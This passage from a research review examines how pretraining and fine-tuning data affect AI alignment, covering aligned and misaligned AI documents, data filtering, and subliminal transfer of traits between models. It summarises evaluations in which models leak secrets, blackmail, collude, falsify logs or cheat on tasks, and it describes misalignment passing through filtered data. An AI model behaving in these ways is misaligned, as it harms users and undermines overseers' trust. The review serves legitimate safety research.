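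The paper's headline result, a fall from 38.8% to about 8%, reflects a change in how the model generates answers as well as the change in training data. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a special tag into unsafe passages. When the finished model wrote an answer, a search procedure discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Without this procedure the rate was 23.0%, so the training data account for only about half of the 30-point drop.

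Fine-tuning also contributed to the released model's safety. Minder and colleagues found that the model resisted jailbreaks better than their own models but refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. When they applied their own fine-tuning data to the same pretrained model, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded.

### Documents with opposite messages

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the self-fulfilling hypothesis more directly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Their test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation in which an AI must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of them from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

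For each article question, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses the aligned action, and about as many in which it chooses the misaligned one. The documents were written as research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The researchers generated no documents for the textbook questions.

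They also made a filtered corpus by removing documents that matched a list of AI-related terms. These documents made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. They repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the corpus the same size. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Article questions | Textbook questions |
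|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 500B | 50B | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 500B (453.5B unique) | 50B (46.6B unique) | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned-AI documents | 500B + 5B | 50B + 0.5B | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned-AI documents | 500B + 5B | 50B + 0.5B | 9% | 6% |

The model with aligned documents and the model with misaligned documents both trained on 1% more tokens than the unfiltered one, but the rate on article questions went up with misaligned documents. The fall from 45% to 9% with aligned documents was therefore due to the documents' message, rather than to the extra training or the presence of more text about AI.

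The 45% starting point is harder to interpret. The researchers presented the two answers in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered model may have had little tendency to misbehave and failed to recognise how the answers differed. The aligned documents might then have taught it which kind of answer to expect from an AI, which is narrower than a general disposition to behave well.

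The filter produced a gain of 14 points, but this doesn't show that removing negative portrayals of AI caused the gain, because the blocklist removed most discussion of AI, including neutral and favourable text. Repeated documents also replaced the removed text, though repeating less than a tenth of the corpus probably had little effect.

In their first release, Tice and colleagues tested the aligned documents only in combination with the filter. At readers' request, the later version added an arm with aligned documents and unfiltered data, which completed a two-by-two design. Filtering lowers the rate from 45% to 31% without the aligned documents, but the filtered and unfiltered models perform about equally well when the documents are included. A developer who adds the documents apparently gains little from also filtering the corpus.

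### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimization. Afterwards, the filter's advantage had largely disappeared. In the first release, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 46% of the time, and the filtered model's rate was at most about five points lower. The aligned documents had a more lasting effect. In the later version, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

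The misaligned documents had opposite effects in the two versions. In the first release, the model trained on about 400 million tokens of them and was worse than the unfiltered model after post-training without a system prompt, at 60% compared with 46%. In the later version, it trained on 5.5 billion tokens spread through pretraining and midtraining, and was better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The sign of an effect in a base model doesn't reliably predict its sign after post-training.

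The error bars reflect only variation in prompt wording. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end GPU, so the researchers didn't repeat any with a new seed. The runs with documents throughout pretraining also used the ordinary data in a different order. Chance is unlikely to explain a 36-point gap in the base models, but it could explain some of the smaller differences after post-training. Chance may also have affected capabilities. The model with aligned documents throughout averaged 45% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

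### How close the documents were to the test

One reader of the first release guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions, and cited the weaker results from long-form fiction as evidence. In the fiction experiment, stories favourably portrayed AI systems with a newly invented name, and the researchers then prompted the model under that name.

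Tice's team attributed the weaker result to density. They estimated that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of how the AI should behave. As in the fiction comparison described earlier, density and closeness to the test changed together. Testing an equally dense set of documents about unrelated situations would separate their effects.

The textbook questions partly answer the objection. No document was based on them, yet the misalignment rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model can't simply have memorised the right action for each question. But a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on overlapping themes. The textbook result shows that what the model learned carries over to new questions of this kind, but it is only weak evidence of what the model would do with real tools and a long task.

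Tice's team continued to fine-tune the models on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and programming questions. The unfiltered model drifted back towards its higher base rate, while the model trained with aligned documents improved. This durability might come from training on the documents early or from their content. The reader also proposed giving an ordinary pretrained model exactly the same documents at the end, followed by the same post-training and further fine-tuning, so that only the timing would differ.

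The team agreed that the experiment was worth doing, and gave two reasons for early training that held regardless of the experiment's outcome. Developers may want to reserve the last training steps for capabilities, because later fine-tuning can damage those capabilities. A model that starts post-training with good tendencies may also be less likely to learn to fake good behaviour.

The later version of the paper includes two arms that add aligned documents late in training. One received 500 million tokens of these documents during midtraining only. The other received the same documents after midtraining, along with 500 million tokens of repeated midtraining text. In the base models, adding the documents later had a larger effect. After post-training, the rate was 13.2% for the model that received the documents throughout training and 15.2% for the model that received them last.

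The model with documents throughout training had 5.5 billion tokens of them, 11 times as many as the late arms, so this comparison does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The late arms do show that a developer can get most of the measured benefit from far fewer documents, without repeating pretraining. Minder and colleagues' early and late arms, described earlier, came closer to isolating timing, and adding the documents early had a clear advantage on values.

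### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment that used documents from Tice and colleagues' collection to train a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One arm trained on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, between pretraining and post-training. A second trained on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. They did equally well on tests of science and programming, so a difference in capability can't explain a difference in alignment.

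| Test | Aligned compared with misaligned documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' questions | Aligned better | Aligned above, misaligned below |
| Seven chat evaluations | Similar on five; each better on one | Both equal or better on all seven |
| Agentic evaluations, averaged | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the multiple-choice questions, the arms ranked in the order the hypothesis predicts, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The chat evaluations, which resembled the documents less, covered deception in real ChatGPT conversations, compliance with the company's behaviour rules, blackmail, the removal of safety checks and other behaviours. On these evaluations, the two kinds of document usually had similar effects, though the aligned documents gave better results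 on blackmail and the misaligned ones gave better results on a test of concern for human well-being.

The model trained on aligned documents matched or beat the baseline on every chat evaluation, but training on examples of bad behaviour usually worked just as well. The AI's choices in the documents therefore can't be the main cause of these results. Without the misaligned arm, a reader could easily have credited the good examples.

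OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment more salient, so that the model more readily connects a situation with questions of honesty or oversight. It may then learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. The messages of the two sets were also less opposed than their labels suggest. One document in the misaligned set is a news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw. The article discusses the implications for future safety design, so a model could learn that staying quiet was a fault.

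Extra training remains a possible explanation alongside salience, because both document arms trained on 340 million more tokens than the baseline. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need two more arms of the same size. One would train on neutral documents about AI safety, which explain the issues without showing an AI choose well or badly. The other would train on synthetic documents with the same formats but unrelated subjects, such as farming or architecture. The table shows which arms should improve on chat tests under each explanation.

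| Cause of the chat gain | Aligned documents | Misaligned documents | Neutral AI documents | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples | Yes | No | No | No |
| Salience of alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extra training or synthetic text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's results rule out the first row as a general explanation for the chat gains but can't distinguish between the other two. Testing the unrelated documents would distinguish between them. Testing the neutral AI documents would show whether the topic alone is enough to produce the gains, or whether the documents need to show an AI facing a choice.

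Minder and colleagues ran something close to a neutral arm in their smaller experiments, with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They replaced the first-person reflections in their pretraining documents with summaries. The model trained on summaries followed the constitution about as well as the plain baseline and resisted jailbreaks slightly better. The model trained on the full reflections did better on both measures, so the extra synthetic text alone doesn't explain the gain in constitution following in that study. This result can't settle whether salience explains OpenAI's result, because a summary of a web page is not a neutral discussion of AI safety.

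The three arms' averages on agentic tests were statistically indistinguishable. These tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The model with aligned documents scored best on two scheming tests, which involved collusion between agents and falsified logs, and worst on another that involved checking a long document. With this many tests and one model per arm, some reversals are likely by chance.

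Tice viewed the results more favourably. The effect on the multiple-choice questions had persisted through extensive reinforcement learning, chat scores had improved, and both kinds of document had helped on some of the scheming tests that the collection targeted more clearly. But Tice accepted that scores on agentic tests had not broadly improved, and that generalising from descriptions to agentic behaviour may be harder. Tice also agreed that most of the effect probably came from salience and not from giving the model a particular character. The team had spent about three days making the documents to answer a narrow experimental question, and Tice expected better documents to have a stronger effect.

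Better documents may help, and OpenAI also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But the improvement in chat scores was measured against a model that skipped the stage. Without a control model trained on unrelated text, it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on the documents being about AI.

### Unrelated text as the control

Baines and colleagues included the control that OpenAI's study lacks. They invented a setting called Dispatch, in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had fewer voyages that year, or it can choose the cheapest crew. Because the setting is fictional, a model can't have learned the charter in pretraining.

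One arm trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. Both mixed these documents with an equal amount of ordinary text. The control arm trained only on ordinary text, with the same total number of tokens. All three arms then received the same instruction training and a final round of fine-tuning on 8,192 Dispatch assignments.

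In the main experiment, the final assignments were ambiguous because the charter and the lowest price led to the same crew. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the charter and the lowest price led to different crews. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents. After training on profit documents, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Documents can therefore determine which motive a model learns from examples that fit both.

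The effect was fragile, and charter-following fell to 13% when 2% of the final assignments favoured profit. These 164 cases, in which the clerk broke the charter to save money, contained between 45,000 and 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures). In the reverse experiment, the same number of charter-following cases lowered the profit-trained model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

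The 190 million tokens of midtraining and the 164 altered examples aren't equally informative about the final task. The ambiguous assignments give the model no reason to prefer either motive. In the altered set, choosing the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 assignments, while following the charter fits only 8,028, so all 164 examples that distinguish between the motives favour profit. The experiment therefore shows that midtraining doesn't protect a model against a small but consistent error in its fine-tuning data, but not that a few random mistakes would override midtraining. In a mixed version, with 10% of the assignments favouring each motive and the rest ambiguous, the effects of both kinds of document still weakened.

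Chat tests did not reveal the change. After the conflicting fine-tuning, the charter-trained model answered questions about the rules as accurately as before and still stated a preference for following them over making money. A lab that only asked the model about its values would have concluded that the midtraining had worked.

Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit of safety text in pretraining depends on later fine-tuning. Their model made safer choices in moral dilemmas when its fine-tuning conversations were written in the same first-person style as the reflections, but not when they used the original answers from the source datasets.

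### Rules that fine-tuning never shows

Developers hope that documents will cover situations their fine-tuning data miss. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the final assignments, all of which now followed the charter. Both the charter-trained model and the control fully learned the five demonstrated rules, so the documents added nothing there. On the two missing rules, GLM-4.5-Air scored 53% after training on charter documents and 19% after training on unrelated text. Gemma 3 27B scored 37% and 26%.

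Because the token counts were equal, extra training cannot explain these gains. But many of the charter documents showed a clerk applying the rules to particular cases, so they resembled the later task. The researchers therefore removed all documents that demonstrated the two missing rules and replaced them with the same number of tokens describing the rules in general terms. This directly tests the concern about Tice and colleagues' documents, since it makes the documents less like the test while keeping their topic and volume the same.

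Both models gained less from descriptions of the rules alone than from descriptions with worked examples. The paper reports that the gain was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean either the share of the gain that remained or the share that was lost. If it means the share that remained, GLM kept about 25 of its 34 points and Gemma about 4 of its 11. If it means the share that was lost, GLM kept about 9 points and Gemma about 7.

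Minder and colleagues ran a similar test with citations. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of their constitution, then gave the model prompts that should lead it to cite that article. Across five articles, a model that had trained on reflections throughout pretraining cited the held-out article 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while the plain baseline never cited it. Pretraining text can evidently carry over to a model's answers without help from fine-tuning, although citing a principle is easier than acting on it.

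In a second invented setting, documents did not have even this partial effect. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with unusual rules such as a double semicolon at the end of every line. They then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations of four of the rules, leaving out four others. As fine-tuning continued, the models used the demonstrated rules more often and the omitted ones less often. Fine-tuning on part of a specification can therefore weaken what a model has learned about the rest.

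Reinforcement learning also reduced the charter's influence. When a Gemma 4 model answered without reasoning first, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over the control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments. When the model could reason first, it often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them, but chose the cheapest crew anyway. The arms were not matched, since the charter arm had 190 million tokens of midtraining and the control only 50 million. The drop from 34 points to 8 is still informative because both figures involve the same mismatch.

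Baines and colleagues trained only one seed per condition in most of their experiments. The collapse after conflicting fine-tuning is unlikely to be due to chance, since it recurred across three models and a wide range of midtraining budgets. The 11-point gain for Gemma on the missing rules is much less certain, because a different seed could plausibly produce a gap of that size. The estimate of how much of the gain remained without demonstrations is even less certain.

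## Effects that remain after filtering

Developers also use filters to remove harmful data. Maini and colleagues kept harmful pages out of a pretraining corpus, and Kutasov and colleagues discarded transcripts in which the assistant misbehaved. A model trained on the remaining data may still learn the harm, because a filter removes only the examples it detects, and the model and prompt used to generate the data influenced every example.

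In Kutasov and colleagues' honeypot experiments, ethical instructions in the writer's prompt made the transcripts much more effective, even though the researchers deleted those instructions before training. Deleting a bad prompt before training may likewise fail to remove its influence on the model.

### Harmful steps removed from agent transcripts

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 adversarial transcripts of an AI agent completing everyday tasks with software tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the transcripts. Its prompt required the agent to meet an obstacle, such as another program using the same resource, and to clear it with a system command, for example by shutting down the other program or lowering its priority.

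Dixit trained three other models on sets of similar size. Gemini made the filtered set by deleting the harmful steps from the adversarial transcripts. It made the benign set by writing new transcripts from the same task descriptions, without being told to include an obstacle. The outside set was a sample with the same number of tokens from ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples. Dixit also trained a model on benign transcripts written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

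The main tests gave each model an opportunity to leak confidential information or blackmail someone. Dixit sampled 1,000 responses per test.

| Training data | Leaking | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| Benign from the start, by Claude | 11.0% | 0.3% or less |
| Benign from the start, by Gemini | 15.5% | 0.3% or less |
| Adversarial, filtered | 24.6% | 2.6% |
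| Adversarial | 24.9% | 1.7% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference to leaking. Fine-tuning on Gemini's transcripts doesn't by itself explain the filtered model's rate of about 25%. Gemini also wrote the benign arm's transcripts, for the same tasks, and training on those raised the rate only to 15.5%. Comparing only the original, adversarial and filtered models couldn't have ruled out that explanation.

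The benign arm also guards against the opposite mistake of attributing the whole increase to the adversarial prompt. The filtered model scores 20 points higher than the original. Training on ToolACE accounts for 2.7 of those points, which is roughly the effect of fine-tuning on this much tool use. Using Gemini's benign transcripts instead adds another 8.2. Only the remaining 9.1 points reflect the difference between training on transcripts that were benign from the start and training on those that became benign through filtering.

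Dixit concludes that the adversarial intent is spread through the transcripts, beyond the harmful steps. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The filter left the system messages and tool definitions untouched, and only the adversarial prompt had included a request for tools that monitor resources. A filtered transcript can therefore still list monitoring tools that the agent never uses. Dixit found no suspicious tool names, but even ordinary tools could make the two sets differ.

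The filter also deleted some harmless steps, such as checks on whether the agent had permission to use a system. Agents in the filtered transcripts may therefore seem more careless than agents in the benign ones. This could have made the trained model worse, cancelling out any improvement from removing harmful commands. To test this, a researcher could use Gemini to write benign transcripts with the same tool lists and permission checks, then run the same filter over them.

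Dixit leaves open whether the tendency comes from the wording of the tools and their inputs or from the order of the steps, and suggests testing this by replacing the names with random synonyms. The study also used supervised fine-tuning to imitate reinforcement learning transcripts, so it can't show whether the effect would occur in actual reinforcement learning. The change in behaviour was also narrow. None of the models schemed in a separate set of agentic tests, and scores on broader safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts regardless of the training dataset.

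The "almost no difference" is less exact than it looks, because the 95% interval for the effect of filtering on leaking runs from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of about 3.5. Each scenario also used a single prompt, which Dixit acknowledges as a significant limitation, so the 1,000 responses precisely measure behaviour in only one situation. There was also only one model per dataset. If retraining with a new seed changed the rate by 3 points, as in the earlier invented safety test, the 9-point gap between the filtered and benign arms would be about two standard errors.

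### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025) that a trait can pass between models through data with no visible connection to it. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe and extend the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). A prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls, and the teacher continues short lists of numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. They fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the prompt about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

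The filter here lets no words through, which is about as strict as a content filter can be. But the teacher's prompt slightly changes which numbers it tends to generate, and the student learns the same tendencies. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns a single vector that is added to its internal activations and has nearly the same effect as the teacher's prompt. An animal preference is harmless, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites experiments in which misalignment passed from teacher to student in this way.

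Cloud and colleagues also varied the teacher's and student's base models, and transfer through numbers largely disappeared when the two base models differed. If the numbers contained a hidden message that any model could learn to read, a student with a different base model should have picked up the trait as well. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that when both models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any task moves the student's weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's weights moved.

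In later experiments, a different base model weakened the effect but didn't always prevent it. Feng and colleagues had a Qwen model that "loved" cats write a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student did so in only a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used a stricter comparison. For each student, they trained a control with the same settings on numbers from a teacher that had no added preference. This rules out training on numbers in general as the reason a student names a certain animal more often. A student passed if its probability of naming the target animal was higher than that of every control. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students passed when they shared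 the teacher's base model, and 19% did when the base models differed in both initial weights and order of pretraining data. Among students that passed, this probability typically rose by 35 percentage points in the matching pairs and by less than 1 point in the others. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

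For some traits the effect between model families is much larger. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes an experiment in which a prompt gave a Qwen teacher a false identity. The researchers removed every mention of the identity's name from the teacher's data, then trained Gemma students on it and control students on data from an unprompted Qwen model. Each of the five identities they tried became the student's top-ranked answer about which model it was. Choosing a writer from another model family therefore doesn't reliably keep the writer's traits out of a laboratory's own model.

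### Why checking each example can miss the trait

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the numbers matters. They recorded how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers. They took sequences from a model without the preference and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. Across three Pythia models, students trained on the random sequences acquired 40% to 92% of the preference that the original sequences produced. In OLMo, a larger model, the share was 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

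When frequencies do carry the preference, a filter that judges one example at a time has almost nothing to detect. Suppose a number normally makes up 1.0% of a teacher's output and the prompt raises its share to 1.2%. In a list of ten numbers, it will appear 0.12 times on average instead of 0.10, a difference too small to notice. In 10,000 such lists, it will appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, and the standard deviation is only about 31. Training uses all 10,000 lists, so it can pick up the excess that the filter misses.

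But some traits survive because the filter missed examples that a better one would have caught. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher prompted to hold a preference answers ordinary Alpaca instructions, and a judge removes answers that hint at the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, even when they come from a different model family than the teacher. Feng and colleagues re-examined the data from a teacher prompted to favour Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A different judge with the same instructions rejected about half of a sample of these answers, but only 2% of the others. When they generated the data again and filtered them with the new judge, students named Catholicism about half as often, though this result comes from a single seed.

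Dixit's results look more like phantom transfer than like the number experiments, since Gemini wrote the transcripts and a Llama model learned from them. If so, a more thorough filter might remove some of the remaining effect. Dixit could test this by filtering the adversarial transcripts again with a different model.

The amount of filtered data also matters. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with number sequences, a model whose weights were all free to change barely acquired the preference from 25,800 examples, naming the cat 3% of the time, but acquired it strongly from 500,000. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, transferred the preference from far fewer examples. Its most restricted form reached 87% with the same 25,800. Training longer on the same data helped much less than adding new examples. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, the less restricted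 models still had a weaker preference than after two passes over 25,800. A laboratory could therefore find no unwanted trait when it tests its filtered data in a small pilot, yet still produce one in the full run.

### Removing conversations with a common opening

Traces of the writer can also be easy to see yet not look wrong in any single conversation. In an informal research update from 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described training Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic conversations that showed desirable traits. In some conversations in one early set, the assistant asked users to clarify vague questions. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?"

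The team built a tool to find such patterns in a whole dataset. The tool used a language model to list features that recurred in batches of conversations, then count how often each appeared in a larger sample. Two kinds of opening each appeared in more than 20% of the conversations. One stated directly whether the user's premise was right, and the other validated the user's feelings. For each pattern, the team removed the conversations that contained it and trained a new model.

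After filtering, direct openings fell from 52% of the model's answers to 41%, and validating openings fell from 26% to 20%. The filter may have missed milder examples, or the model may have learned these habits from the ordinary conversations in the mixture. How much of the added habit the filter removed depends on the rate in a model that never trained on the synthetic data. If that model already opened 40% of its answers directly, the filter removed nearly all of the added habit, but if its rate was 10%, the filter removed only about a quarter.

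In the safety test, the trained model played a therapist and another model played a client who tried to get a delusion confirmed. The two models trained on filtered data did about as well as the one trained on the full set, and all three did much better than a model trained without synthetic data. The team took this as some evidence against its suspicion that validating a user's feelings leads a model to validate delusions.

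Google DeepMind's account doesn't mention replacing the removed conversations. If the team didn't replace them, each filtered model was trained on at least a fifth fewer synthetic conversations. A similar score could then mean either that the openings don't affect the score or that removing them helped while the loss of other useful content did equal harm. Removing the same number of conversations at random would measure the effect of the smaller dataset. But emotional conversations are probably more likely to open with validation, so the filter may also have removed examples of responding to distressed users. Rewriting only the openings would be better, since it would preserve both the number of conversations and their subjects.

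### Ordinary data that weaken refusals

The influence a developer wants to remove can also come from ordinary training data. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent harmless fine-tuning data from making a model more willing to answer harmful requests. It found that fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally but had become more compliant in general.

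Their filter scores each training example by how far it would push the model towards compliance. Let *v* be the average difference between the model's activations when it complies with harmful requests and when it refuses them. For a training response *y*′ and the model's own response *y* to the same prompt, the score is

score = (*h*(*y*′) − *h*(*y*)) · *v*,

where *h* is the average activation over a response at one chosen layer and *v* is scaled to length 1. In practice, the researchers save computation by estimating *h*(*y*) from the last token of the prompt.

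They took 10,000 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the 2,000 with the highest scores and fine-tuned on the other 8,000. The table shows the percentage of direct harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 set that led to a harmful answer. The last column shows how much of the increase caused by fine-tuning disappeared with the filter.

| Model and data | Original model | All 10,000 | Filtered 8,000 | Increase removed |
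|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% | 86% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% | 39% |

The filter helped in every setting, but with Llama 3 and Dolly the rate was still 60%, nearly five times that of the original model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth in compliance to the cumulative effect of all the examples, which would explain why removing the worst fifth leaves so much of it. (The published results contain some suspicious repeats. The scores of the unfiltered Qwen model on Dolly match those of Llama 3 with a rival filter on all three safety tests, so one set is probably a copying error.)

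The filtered models also trained on 20% less data. Comparing them with a model trained on a random 8,000 of the 10,000 examples would show how much of the improvement came from this reduction and how much from the choice of examples. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their random control used only 1,000 examples, for comparison with the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring ones.

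That control does allow a rough estimate. For Llama 3 on Dolly, the attack success rate averaged 37% after training on 1,000 random examples and 79% after training on all 10,000. If the rate rises by the same amount each time the data grows by the same factor, removing a random fifth would lower it by about 4 points, to 75%. The choice of examples would then account for about 15 points of the filter's 19-point reduction.

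Results from the rival filters also suggest that the smaller dataset had little effect. GradSafe, which compares the training signals from different examples, removed the same number of examples from Dolly as DataShield did, but lowered Llama 3.1's rate only from 80.5% to 78.75%, while DataShield lowered it to 47%. This comparison can't replace a test that removes examples at random, because a poor filter may remove examples that were protecting the model.

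A stricter filter could prevent more of the damage. After training on only the 1,000 lowest-scoring Dolly examples, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests, fewer than before fine-tuning. But these examples were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage, and their answers were short. The highest-scoring examples had longer answers and included far more brainstorming and open-ended questions. As with other score-based selection, part of the gain may come from answer length and task type. A random control matched on both would show whether the score identifies any additional risk. A developer who wants a model for open-ended work would also have to check whether it had become worse at that work, since the strict filter removes most of the relevant examples.
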